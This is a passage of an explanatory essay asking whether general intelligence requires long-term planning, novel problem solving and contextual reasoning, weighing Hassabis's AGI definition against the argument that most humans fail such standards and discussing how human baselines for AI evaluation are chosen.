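# Does general intelligence require long-term planning, novel problem solving and contextual reasoning? What human performance shows

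## What the dispute is about and what the terms mean

General intelligence is the ability to do well across many kinds of tasks and situations. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since the early 1900s, and computer scientists took up the phrase about a century later. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a colleague, Ben Goertzel, who was planning a book about machines that could do many things, not only play poker or read text aloud. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg recalls that he meant it as the name of a field of study. People then began to ask when AGI would arrive, using the term for a thing rather than a field, and that use needed a definition. Legg did not supply one at the time and now thinks a clearer one might have helped.

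People disagree about what belongs in the definition of general intelligence. Three capacities often proposed are planning over long periods, solving unfamiliar problems, and using context to work out what a situation calls for. On the *definitional view*, these capacities are part of what general intelligence is, even if people exercise them imperfectly. According to the *shortfall argument*, general intelligence does not require them, because people are generally intelligent and often fail at all three.

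### Hassabis's list and the reply to it

Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, gave a demanding version of the definitional view in early 2026, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind (he is now its chair). In an interview that Kantrowitz (2026) published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and stressed that "all" included those behind the best work of scientists and artists. The system would have to be able to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, or start a new genre of art, rather than just solve a difficult equation. He thought AI systems were nowhere near that. He also thought they lacked continual learning, because companies freeze a model before releasing it and the model itself doesn't change in response to what users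 tell it.

A few weeks later, at a summit in New Delhi, he added to the list. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *DeepMind CEO* that he said AI systems could plan over the short term but, unlike people, not over years. He also complained that a system good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could still get elementary maths wrong if the question was phrased in a certain way. He thought a truly general intelligence should not be so inconsistent. He had now named four things that AI systems lack: continual learning, long-term planning, consistency and the highest creativity.

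Hassabis's forecast has changed since then, but his definition has not. In January he told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away; by October he expected it in two to three, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system learns only what people knew up to 1911 and then has to arrive at general relativity on its own. Legg and Hassabis are two of the three directors of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Its launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain and, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, predicts that the remaining gaps will close soon. The list therefore records how Hassabis saw machines at one moment. The standard behind it does not go out of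 date in the same way, because it is a claim about people.

The reply to Hassabis's list is that most people would fail it too. Hardly anyone has founded a branch of physics, students abandon courses halfway through, and a good mathematician can get a restaurant bill wrong. This reply predates the list. Legg remarked in 2023 that some people wanted to set the bar so high that most humans would not pass it, and Marcus quotes him in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that "anything a human can do" sounds like an ordinary standard but is in fact a standard for geniuses, because human ability varies so much. A strict reading may exclude even Einstein, since nobody is world-class at everything.

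Four academics at the University of California San Diego have made a more careful version of the case. According to Erika Johnson of that university, they argue that general intelligence cannot require perfection or universal mastery, because no individual human has either. Eddy Keming Chen, the philosopher among them, thinks that people who require these have confused general intelligence with superintelligence, meaning ability beyond the human range. The four also conclude that large language models already have general intelligence, but a reader can accept everything they claim about people without accepting that conclusion.

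When Kantrowitz suggested that a machine able to do everything on Hassabis's list would count as superintelligent, Hassabis flatly disagreed, saying that Einstein and Feynman were individual humans who came up with new theories. Such feats are rare, he said, but possible "with the human brain architecture". He would reserve the word "superintelligence" for things no human brain can do, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions.

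Hassabis compares the machine with everything human brains have ever achieved, while his critics compare it with an individual person. His standard makes sense for an engineer who wants to know whether anyone has yet reproduced everything that brains do. It is much less helpful for deciding whether a particular mind is generally intelligent, because we can infer very little about Einstein's neighbours from his achievements, and almost everybody considers the neighbours generally intelligent too.

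Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of AI companies, objects to the reply on different grounds. He points out that people are bad at multiplying long numbers, and that nobody would buy a calculator just because it did better than the average person. It is fair to demand more than average human performance from a tool, but it is less clear that this demand bears on what general intelligence is. Marcus's own earlier definition required "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", which leaves open how reliable people are.

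### Four families of definition

The oldest family comes from psychology. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in classics also tended to do well in French, mathematics and telling musical pitches apart. The pattern has held up. When several hundred people take a vocabulary test, solve a puzzle with coloured blocks and repeat a string of digits backwards, those who score above average on one task tend, with many exceptions, to score above average on the others. A statistical method called factor analysis condenses what the tests share into a single score for each person. Psychologists call the shared part the general factor, or *g*. They still disagree about whether it comes from one thing in the brain or many overlapping things.

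The general factor, *g*, is less help in this dispute than its name suggests, because it describes differences between people. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, test scores would not correlate and there would be no factor to extract, though everyone could think as well as before. A two-hour battery of tests also doesn't directly measure whether someone can pursue a goal for months. Long-term planning may well correlate with *g*, but only studies of people could show this, since planning is not part of how *g* is defined.

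In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence meant to fit any agent, human or otherwise. They defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that takes in actions and gives back observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a job. They also wrote the definition as a formula, a weighted sum of how well the agent does in each environment. The formula does not name any specific capacity. Planning counts because some environments reward an agent only long after it acts, and an agent that cannot wait or prepare will do badly in those, though it may do well enough in others to make up for it. The formula measures intelligence by degree and sets no minimum score for counting as intelligent.

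François Chollet, another computer scientist, objected in 2019 that skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence, since enough practice can produce it. He proposed measuring how efficiently someone acquires new skills, allowing for what they knew at the start. If two people with the same starting knowledge play a card game equally well, but one learned it in an evening and the other needed a year, the quick learner is more intelligent in Chollet's sense. Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* similarly describes AGI as the ability to take very little information and adapt to highly novel situations. In these definitions, novel problem solving is central and planning over months hardly appears. Hassabis also has some sympathy with this approach. He told Kantrowitz that by "general" he means general learning, and that learning is almost a defining feature of AGI.

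Most of the dispute is within the last family, whose members define general intelligence as matching the range of human abilities but disagree about which humans to use as the standard. Legg's "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive things that people can typically do. He sets the standard there for the same reason the shortfall argument gives, which is that a higher one would require things many people cannot do. He uses a separate term, "full AGI", for the whole span of human achievement, including new theories and symphonies. That is close to what Hassabis simply calls AGI, so part of the apparent disagreement between the two founders is about labels. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard between these two, that of a well-educated adult, and explicitly says this does not mean the combined knowledge of all such adults.

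Typical human performance is a harder standard than it sounds. Legg would first give a machine thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure would disqualify it. If it passed, a team would spend a month or two looking for any other cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine cannot. Few individuals would pass such a test, because almost everyone falls below the typical level at something, such as reading maps or remembering faces.

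### The three capacities

*Long-term planning* means choosing and ordering actions towards a goal weeks or months away, carrying them out, and adjusting them as needed. A student on a year-long evening course in bookkeeping, for example, has to enrol, keep Tuesdays free, start studying well before the exam, and rearrange the spring when a child falls ill in March. Hendrycks and colleagues define planning much less strictly, as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a goal. Their definition would cover a five-minute errand, or a good study timetable that the student drew up in September and abandoned in October.

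Hassabis gave the example of taking a four-year degree to get a better job in ten years' time. He described such plans as ones "that we all do quite effortlessly", which is a claim about people that can be checked. A university also supplies a timetable, deadlines and tutors, and the same student might achieve something quite different without them.

*Novel problem solving* means solving a problem for which the solver has no learned procedure. Suppose a washing machine in a rented flat stops with the door locked and water in the drum. The guest has never seen the model and has no manual. She checks the power, looks for a way to let the water out, finds a small hatch near the floor and guesses that it hides a drain. She is using what she already knows about plugs and pipes, which the definition allows. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise ask for problems that nobody can solve by relying *exclusively*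 on learned habits and scripts. The same fault would not be a novel problem for a repairer who opens that hatch every week.

A solution can be new to the person who finds it, as the guest's is, or new to the world, as general relativity was. Hassabis means the second kind when he asks for the highest creativity. "People solve unfamiliar problems" and "people invent what nobody has thought of" are different claims, and people on both sides can switch between them without noticing.

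*Contextual reasoning* means using the situation, above all what other people know, want and mean, to decide what a remark or event calls for. Suppose a man invites a colleague to dinner and she answers, "What a lovely idea, let me see how the week goes." She hasn't said no, but he infers that she is declining because she said the same thing twice last month and hasn't asked which evening he meant. He is relying partly on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and wishes to others and to see that these may differ from one's own, and partly on knowledge of how invitations go. Hassabis does not list this kind of social understanding separately, but Hendrycks and colleagues include theory of mind in their list, and it is hard to see how anyone could match the human range without it.

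### Competence and performance

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, which is what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, which is what the speaker does on a given occasion, when memory, distraction and fatigue all interfere. For example, a fluent English speaker who is tired and in a hurry might say "the keys to the cabinet is on the table". She knows the rule she broke, because she gets thousands of other sentences right and will correct this one if she hears it read back. A beginner might say the same words because he has not learned the rule. More broadly, competence is what a mind can do under good conditions.

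The distinction matters here because the shortfall argument starts from failures, which may or may not reflect a lack of ability. The student who gave up bookkeeping in October may have been unable to follow a year-long plan, or she may have been able to but lost interest. To tell which, we need to see what happens when conditions improve, such as whether she finishes a course she cares about or one with a tutor who phones her. Without such evidence, "she could have done it" could excuse any failure.

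Hassabis's demand for consistency is about performance, since a system that solves a hard problem and gets an easy one wrong has still shown some mathematical competence. His remark about brain architecture is about competence. It credits human beings in general with a competence that only a few of them have ever displayed, and it extends the term from what a particular person could do under good conditions to what someone else with the same kind of brain could do.

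### Three questions

Suppose that a hundred people enrol on the bookkeeping course and forty finish. These numbers don't settle whether general intelligence *requires* long-term planning. Would a mind that could never follow a plan for a year, under any conditions, still be generally intelligent? That depends on what we use the term "general intelligence" for and what other abilities a mind would have to lose if it couldn't plan.

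Anyone who defines general intelligence this way also has to choose a *threshold*, the level of the capacity that the definition demands, and give reasons for it. If finishing some long course at some point in life is enough, the sixty who dropped out may also pass, because they once finished something else. If the definition requires success nearly every time, most of the forty may fail. A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggests the level of the median person after a month's training, because most people do not know the rules of chess but could learn them. People who argue about whether humans "can plan" have often chosen different thresholds without saying so.

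Whether people *meet* the threshold is a factual question, and answering it requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a task under stated conditions. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, responds to OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" by asking which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools. The same kind of question applies to the hundred students, because forty of them finishing would be a different finding if they were all retired accountants than if they all had night jobs and no childcare.

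## The argument that people fall short too, premise by premise

The reply to Hassabis's list has three premises and a conclusion. Here C stands for a capacity, such as long-term planning, and T stands for a threshold.

1. If general intelligence requires C at threshold T, then anyone who lacks C at T lacks general intelligence.
2. Most people lack C at T.
3. Most people are generally intelligent.
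4. So general intelligence does not require C at T.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If general intelligence required C at T, everyone below the threshold would lack general intelligence. Most people are below it, so most people would lack general intelligence, which contradicts the third premise. Two majorities of the same group always overlap, so some people are both below the threshold and generally intelligent, and each of them is a counterexample to the requirement. For example, if 60 people in a hundred fall below the threshold and 70 of the same hundred are generally intelligent, at least 30 must be both, because 60 + 70 − 100 = 30.

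A single counterexample would be enough to refute the claim that general intelligence requires these abilities. Critics cite "most people" because it is easy to deny that one unusual person is generally intelligent, but hardly anyone is willing to deny it of the majority.

### A threshold too high or too low

If generally intelligent people fall short of some level of ability, general intelligence cannot require that level or any higher one, but it may still require a lower level that they do reach. Suppose that sixty of the hundred bookkeeping students drop out of the year-long course, but all hundred have at some time kept to a plan for a month. If the sixty are generally intelligent, general intelligence cannot require finishing a year's course. Nor can it require finishing every long project one begins, since the sixty have failed to do that too. But their dropping out is no evidence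 against requiring the ability to keep to a plan for a month, because they have all done so.

The level of planning ability required for general intelligence can be no higher than that of the weakest planner who is still generally intelligent. To show that general intelligence requires no planning, a critic would have to find a generally intelligent person who cannot plan at all.

This creates a dilemma. If the threshold is high, the definition excludes people whom almost everybody considers generally intelligent, which counts against the definitional view. If it is low, people pass and the requirement stands, which counts against the shortfall argument. Both sides can easily miss the dilemma by dropping T halfway through. A critic shows that people seldom carry out ten-year plans and concludes that general intelligence doesn't require planning, when it follows only that it doesn't require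 planning as good as that. Defenders can make the opposite mistake by pointing out that everybody plans and then requiring ten-year plans.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, finds a similar dilemma in defining general intelligence as the ability to solve any problem. If "any problem" has no limits, nothing can qualify, because mathematicians have proved that no procedure solves every case of certain problems. If it does have limits, Majumdar argues, the phrase just means competence within the area they define. The low threshold for planning is more useful, because although practically every adult meets it, it still excludes many things, such as a pocket calculator, which cannot keep to a plan for a month.

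### The version in *Nature*

The four San Diego academics, Chen, Belkin and colleagues, made their case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026). They start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They point out that "a human" could mean the best human at each task, one person who is good at everything, or an ordinary person who is good at many things and hopeless at some. No individual has ever fit either of the first two descriptions.

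They then set aside four supposed requirements that Johnson lists: perfection, universal mastery, a mind that works the way a human mind does, and ability beyond the human range. They use the shortfall argument against all of these except the human-like mind. They also cite the octopus against universal mastery, since it can control its eight arms independently and no human can.

The shortfall argument works only against requirements that people don't meet, so it can't rule out the requirement that a mind work like a human one, which every human mind meets. For requirements that people do meet, Chen and colleagues use thought experiments instead, such as an alien with no body who talks to us by radio. They treat autonomy in the same way. In a passage quoted under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they compare language models to the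 Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that answers accurately when asked but never starts anything itself. They think such an oracle would still count as intelligent.

This matters for long-term planning, since an oracle need never pursue a goal of its own for a year. One of the site's readers, Will Conner, was unconvinced. Conner finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, and complains that the four give no real argument against this. Conner also notices a slide from "intelligent" to "generally intelligent". Most people would probably grant that the oracle is intelligent, but whether it is *generally* intelligent is the point in dispute, and the example alone doesn't settle it. (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus have published a rebuttal of the *Nature* article.)

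Chen and colleagues also answer the demand for a new general relativity. They sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second is olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third, which they label superhuman, is revolutionary scientific discovery. Hassabis would dispute that label, because he thinks the definition should include discoveries that human brains have made. But Chen and colleagues are right that few humans make such discoveries, and this is enough to refute a requirement that every generally intelligent individual make one.

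They give no exact threshold of their own, and say that any exact one is "inevitably arbitrary". This doesn't weaken their argument, because we can know that a bar is too high without knowing where it should be, just as we can tell that seven feet is too high a minimum for calling someone tall.

### What "requires" can mean

The first premise is trivially true under two senses of "requires". In the first, C is part of the definition, as being unmarried is part of the definition of a bachelor. In the second, C is necessary but not part of the definition. For example, the definition of a chess player doesn't mention a working heart, but nobody plays chess without one. Conner says autonomy might be necessary for general intelligence in this second sense. In both senses, a single genuine exception refutes the claim that C is required.

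People also say that something "takes" planning when they mean only that planning is a typical sign of it, as a cough is of a cold. A person can have a cold without coughing. Chen and colleagues largely treat abilities as signs of this kind when they write that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." If long-term planning is only a sign of general intelligence, the first premise is false for planning. A person's failure to plan would then be some evidence against general intelligence, but success at other tasks could outweigh it.

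The fourth possibility is that planning is one item in a cluster. The philosopher Berys Gaut developed this idea for the concept of art, and Helliwell quotes his conditions in *AI and the Cluster Account of Art*. If an object has all the properties on the list, the concept applies, but fewer can also be enough. No single property is necessary, though the object must have some of them. Each property counts towards the concept because of what the concept means. A cough, by contrast, counts towards a diagnosis of a cold only because we have learned that colds cause coughs.

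Anyone who thinks of general intelligence as a cluster of capacities can accept the conclusion of the shortfall argument without giving up the definitional view. Planning, novel problem solving and contextual reasoning are still part of what general intelligence is, even though no single one is required. A critic would need to find generally intelligent people who lack too many of the capacities at once, and separate failure rates for each capacity can't show that such people exist. Suppose that 60 people in 100 fail at planning, 60 at novel problems and 60 at context. Those 180 failures could be spread so that nobody has more than two, which would leave everyone with at least one of the three capacities. Researchers would have to test the same 100 people on all three to learn how many each person lacks.

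The cluster view also has problems. In *clusters without cluster concepts* (2022), the philosopher P. D. Magnus describes how philosophers use it when several things seem relevant to a concept and none seems necessary or sufficient. Magnus and Christy Mag Uidhir have argued that this is a mistake. An obvious worry for general intelligence is that a cluster account can accommodate any counterexample if it doesn't list the relevant abilities or say how many are required. In a later post on the *Nature* article, *Turing cycles*, Magnus calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", and thinks it is a tangle of related things rather than one thing. If so, the answer to "does general intelligence require planning?" might be yes for some of those things and no for others.

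A claim can also hold despite exceptions if it is what linguists and philosophers call a *generic*, a statement about a kind that doesn't give a number. "Humans have two legs" is true, and a man who has lost a leg is still human. Counting doesn't settle whether a generic is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out that we accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about one tick in a hundred does, and reject "humans are right-handed", although more than nine in ten are. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only female ducks lay them.

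Hassabis's list could be defended as a description of humans as a kind. "Human beings plan years ahead" may be true even if many people don't follow through on their plans, just as "ducks lay eggs" is true even though male ducks don't. His remark about what is possible with the human brain's architecture is also about the kind. Some philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition would add that such sentences describe what is proper to a form of life, so a person who cannot plan falls short of what is proper to humans, as a three-legged horse falls short of what is proper to horses.

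Horses have four legs, but a three-legged horse is still a horse. Similarly, if "generally intelligent beings plan years ahead" is a generic, an individual can fail to plan years ahead and still be generally intelligent, which is what the shortfall argument says. Read this way, the claim allows exceptions, but we can't use it to test whether a particular mind is generally intelligent. The generic reading also makes it easy to accept "people plan years ahead" because some people do, and then take it to mean that nearly everybody does.

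### Failing a task and lacking the ability

The evidence for the second premise usually consists of failures, such as an abandoned course or a miscalculated restaurant bill. That people often fail does not by itself show that they lack the capacity to succeed. Philosophers and psychologists argued over this inference in the 1980s while debating whether humans are rational.

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle called the selection task. Four cards on a table show E, C, 5 and 4, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other". The answer is E and 4, because an even number behind the E or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 5 could break it, but many people choose the 5 and leave out the 4. Stich (1985) reports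 in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that only five students in one group of 128 at a university solved a puzzle of this kind.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found another such error. A month after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, they asked 93 people to rank possible events of the following year by probability. Stich's *Is Man a Rational Animal?* recounts that 68 per cent thought Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut support to local governments than to support unwed mothers at all. The first outcome cannot be more likely, because it cannot happen without the second.

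The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen replied in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), where he argued that it cannot. In his view, we justify rules of good reasoning by collecting people's untutored judgements about particular inferences ("that follows", "that doesn't") and finding the simplest set of principles that fits most of them. A psychologist describing people's underlying competence at reasoning would apply the same method to the same judgements. He concluded that the two projects must arrive at the same principles, so normal adults have a competence that matches the standard. He attributed all their mistakes to performance rather than competence, as Chomsky did with slips of grammar.

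Behavioral and Brain Sciences published Cohen's paper in 1981 with 29 commentaries, including contributions from Wason, Kahneman and Tversky. Stich, who also wrote one, set out his objections at length four years later. Cohen had assumed that everyone has the same competence at reasoning. Stich thought it might vary, as competence in language does between speakers of French and Korean, and that only evidence could settle the question. If it does vary, Cohen's method produces several standards and no way to choose between them. Choosing the majority's standard would make common mistakes count as correct reasoning. For instance, most people ignore the tendency of an unusually high score to be followed by a more ordinary one. Stich concluded that most people reason badly about this, and that the standard comes from experts.

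The experiments provide evidence for both sides. The people who failed were neither exhausted nor upset, so the usual excuses for a slip don't apply. When the experimenters had people uncover a rule-breaking card that they had said they didn't need to see, many agreed that it broke the rule but still insisted that they hadn't needed to see it. By contrast, a tired speaker who says "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" corrects herself when she hears the mistake.

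But a change of subject matter can greatly improve the results. When the cards became envelopes and the rule was "if it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it", 22 people out of 24 (92%) chose correctly, compared with 4% of a different group given the cards. It would be odd to conclude that only the second group understood "if". The improvement has been hard to explain. Stich says that the many later versions of the task form "a bewildering pattern", with no obvious feature that separates the easy ones from the hard ones. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, notes that people are poor at producing logical conclusions but much better at recognising them, and suggests that they often go wrong by working from an incomplete version of the problem. So people seem to have the ability to reason logically but often use it badly.

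Cohen was right that a failure doesn't prove a lack of competence. But his stronger claim, that competence is guaranteed, wouldn't apply to planning even if it held for logic, because it assumes that the standard of good reasoning comes from people's own judgements. Whether someone has finished a four-year degree doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about how plans ought to go. If people have a competence for long plans that they seldom show, someone has to demonstrate it, for example by improving the conditions and seeing whether people start to succeed.

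How much this weakens the second premise depends on whether the definition requires competence or reliable performance. If it requires only competence, a list of human failures doesn't prove the premise. But Hassabis demands reliability when he complains that AI systems solve hard problems and fail at easy ones, and unreliable people fall short of that standard even if they are competent. So the shortfall argument is strong against demands for consistency and much weaker against the claim that a generally intelligent mind must be *able* to plan.

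### Whether people are generally intelligent at all

Chen and colleagues assume the third premise, that humans have general intelligence, and think Turing would have done the same. They call the opposite view coherent and interesting, but too far from most discussion of AI to take up. Kenny Easwaran, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks this assumption is the important step in their argument, and is not convinced that Turing would have agreed.

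Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, holds the opposite view. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and lists many things that software has done and no unaided person could learn to do, such as working out a password from the sound of typing or telling someone's sex and age from a retinal image. He also borrows an example from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun thinks that if a surgeon cut them and reconnected them at random, even in infancy, the child would never learn to see properly, although the scrambled signal would carry the same information.

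Yampolskiy also quotes a passage in which Chollet lists tasks that the human mind isn't built for, including multiplying ten-digit numbers and "long-term planning beyond a few years". The second task is close to the ability that Hassabis says we all exercise effortlessly.

Yampolskiy agrees with the shortfall argument about what people can't do, but he concludes that people aren't generally intelligent. When people fail a demanding requirement, we can give up either the requirement or the belief that people are generally intelligent. Either is logically consistent, so the choice depends on which we are surer of. For most purposes we are surer that people are generally intelligent, because we got the idea of general intelligence from them. Yampolskiy's choice also makes general intelligence the same thing as superintelligence, which he accepts. He calls what people have "limited domain generality",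 meaning that an agent is general in some domains but not all, which is close to what most people mean by general intelligence.

LeCun has made the same point for years. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called "AGI" a misnomer because human intelligence is quite specialised. On a podcast in December 2025, he went further and called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". His example was chess, which he thinks people play terribly because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

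Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, and that such an architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

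In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that they had not confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, they say, means acting intelligently in every computable environment, while general intelligence as Hassabis uses the term seems to mean being able to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They think humans have neither. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they doubt is obvious, real people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots, and that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other humans.

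Their argument about Turing machines is stronger than Hassabis's. An old home computer could also run any program if it had unlimited memory, and nobody considers it generally intelligent. Hassabis credits the brain with what it could do with resources no brain has, which stretches "competence" well past what a person can do under good conditions. Easwaran's comment suggests a further difficulty. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other, but generally much more slowly. If intelligence includes acting in good time, the imitation may be much less intelligent than the original.

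But the third premise depends only on the ordinary sense of "general", doing well across many kinds of task, and not on Hassabis's theory of the brain. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that humans are general in this sense, describing them as capable of "accomplishing or quickly learning a wide range of incredible things", but deny that the range is anywhere near unlimited. The ordinary sense doesn't require an unlimited range. A general practitioner, for example, cannot perform brain surgery.

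Their more troublesome objection is that this is circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then hold up humans as the model of it. Daniel Story, also commenting on Daily Nous, notices something similar in Chen and colleagues, who define general intelligence by the tasks a human can do and later call it anthropocentric bias to insist on tasks that need a body. Majumdar argues that a claim of generality is meaningless until someone states which tasks it covers and with what resources, and adds that "human" isn't a fixed standard, since people differ so much in schooling, culture and tools.

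When we say that most people are generally intelligent, we have in mind a list of tasks that people do. This makes the premise safe, but also partly true by construction. It also leaves room for the definitional view, because its defenders can add year-long projects, unfamiliar problems and tasks that depend on social context, such as handling an awkward dinner invitation. They would then have to say how well a person must do on each of these, and how many a person can fail and still count as generally intelligent.

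## What a human baseline is, and whose performance it measures

To establish the second premise of the shortfall argument, that most people fall below some threshold, researchers have to test people and report a human baseline. "Human level" is the score that a particular group got on a particular occasion, not a fixed mark. To interpret it, we need to know who was tested, how much time and what tools they had, what they stood to gain by doing well, and how the researchers combined their scores into one.

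### Four verdicts from one set of scores

Suppose a mountain rescue team tests applicants in first aid, map reading and weather forecasting, with 20 questions on each. To find out what a good score is, the team gives the same tests to five adults with no special training and to three professional guides. Then an applicant called Nina takes them. These are the (invented) scores:

| | First aid | Map reading | Weather |
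|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 13 | 5 | 6 |
| Boris | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| Chloe | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Dev | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Ewa | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Farid (guide) | 12 | 17 | 13 |
| Greta (guide) | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Hugo (guide) | 18 | 13 | 11 |
| Nina (applicant) | 19 | 15 | 10 |

The median untrained adult, the one in the middle when the scores are put in order, gets 9, 8 and 6, and Nina beats that in all three subjects. The median guide gets 14, 14 and 13, which she beats in two. The best scores in each subject are 18, 17 and 15, and she beats only the first-aid score. The team could also pool the guides' answers and count a question as solved if any of the three got it right. If the pooled scores were 20, 19 and 18, Nina would be behind in all three subjects. So she is above human level in three subjects, two, one or none, depending on which humans we compare her with.

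Nobody in the table matches the best score in every subject, because each guide holds only one of the three records. The pooled score is what a team could achieve if it always knew which member to believe, not any one person's performance. Hassabis's standard, everything that human brains have achieved, pools the best results of the whole species in the same way.

The median looks modest by comparison, but it is harder to reach on several tests than on one. None of the five untrained adults reaches it in all three subjects: Ana and Dev are weak at map reading, Boris at weather, and Chloe and Ewa at first aid.

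ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a case of the problem. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of computer games that scores players on how efficiently they use their actions. ARC Prize originally used the second-best human as the baseline and capped the score for each level at 100 per cent. Some people easily beat the baseline on nearly every level but scored below 100 per cent overall because they did badly on one, so even the top player wasn't guaranteed full marks. ARC Prize has since made the baseline less sensitive to exceptional performances.

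### Which adults?

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The broad sample is meant to cover the full range of human ability. It is limited to adults with this schooling because real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through formal education.

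The people and the AI system would work under the same conditions, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that tools are a difficult issue. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. Letting people search too makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

Researchers would then score the system and the people on ten mental faculties and see where the system ranks among the people on each. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten, and a stronger one that scores at the 99th percentile on all ten. They also consider requiring the system to match the highest human score in the sample on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

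If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them, because half of the sample would pass each one and ten halves multiplied together give 1/1,024. But mental test scores are positively correlated, as Spearman found. If the scores follow bell curves and every two faculties have a correlation of 0.5 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), the figure rises to one in eleven, so most people would still fall below the median on at least one faculty.

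Burnell and colleagues say that a system above all ten medians can match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty taken separately, but far fewer than half of the people would score above all ten medians themselves. The profile can still be used to find a machine's weak spots, but making it a requirement for general intelligence would exclude most of the people who supplied the baseline.

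Adults who finished secondary school are not representative of humanity either. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) criticise AI researchers for often comparing machines with whichever people are easy to find, such as graduate students, collaborators and online workers. They would rather know what share of the world's population could answer a question. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world on these questions, so they use large language models to estimate that share. They give the model the question, a description of the test-takers and the percentage who got it right. The model then estimates the percentage for the world, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school.

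The results were put on a difficulty scale on which each level up divides the number of people who succeed by a fixed factor. If the factor is ten, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a hundred at level 2. The factor differed greatly between abilities. It was about 32 for the volume of material in a question and about 5 for knowledge, so a single factor of ten would have misrepresented both. For social understanding, the fitted line sloped the wrong way, probably because there were too few difficult questions.

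Romero and colleagues could check the estimates only where they already knew the true results. They gave the models the results of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, and had them predict the results of everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by three or four percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren's mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The subgroups' unadjusted TIMSS results had a correlation of about 0.83 with everyone's results, while the models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.7, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. The errors also grew with cultural distance, which is worrying because the method is meant to be used worldwide.

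The problem they are trying to solve is real, though. Burnell and colleagues' sample excludes everyone who left school early, so its median member would probably be much better at algebra than the world's median adult. "The median adult" can therefore mean several different standards, and the choice between them matters most for abilities that schools teach.

### Time, format and pay

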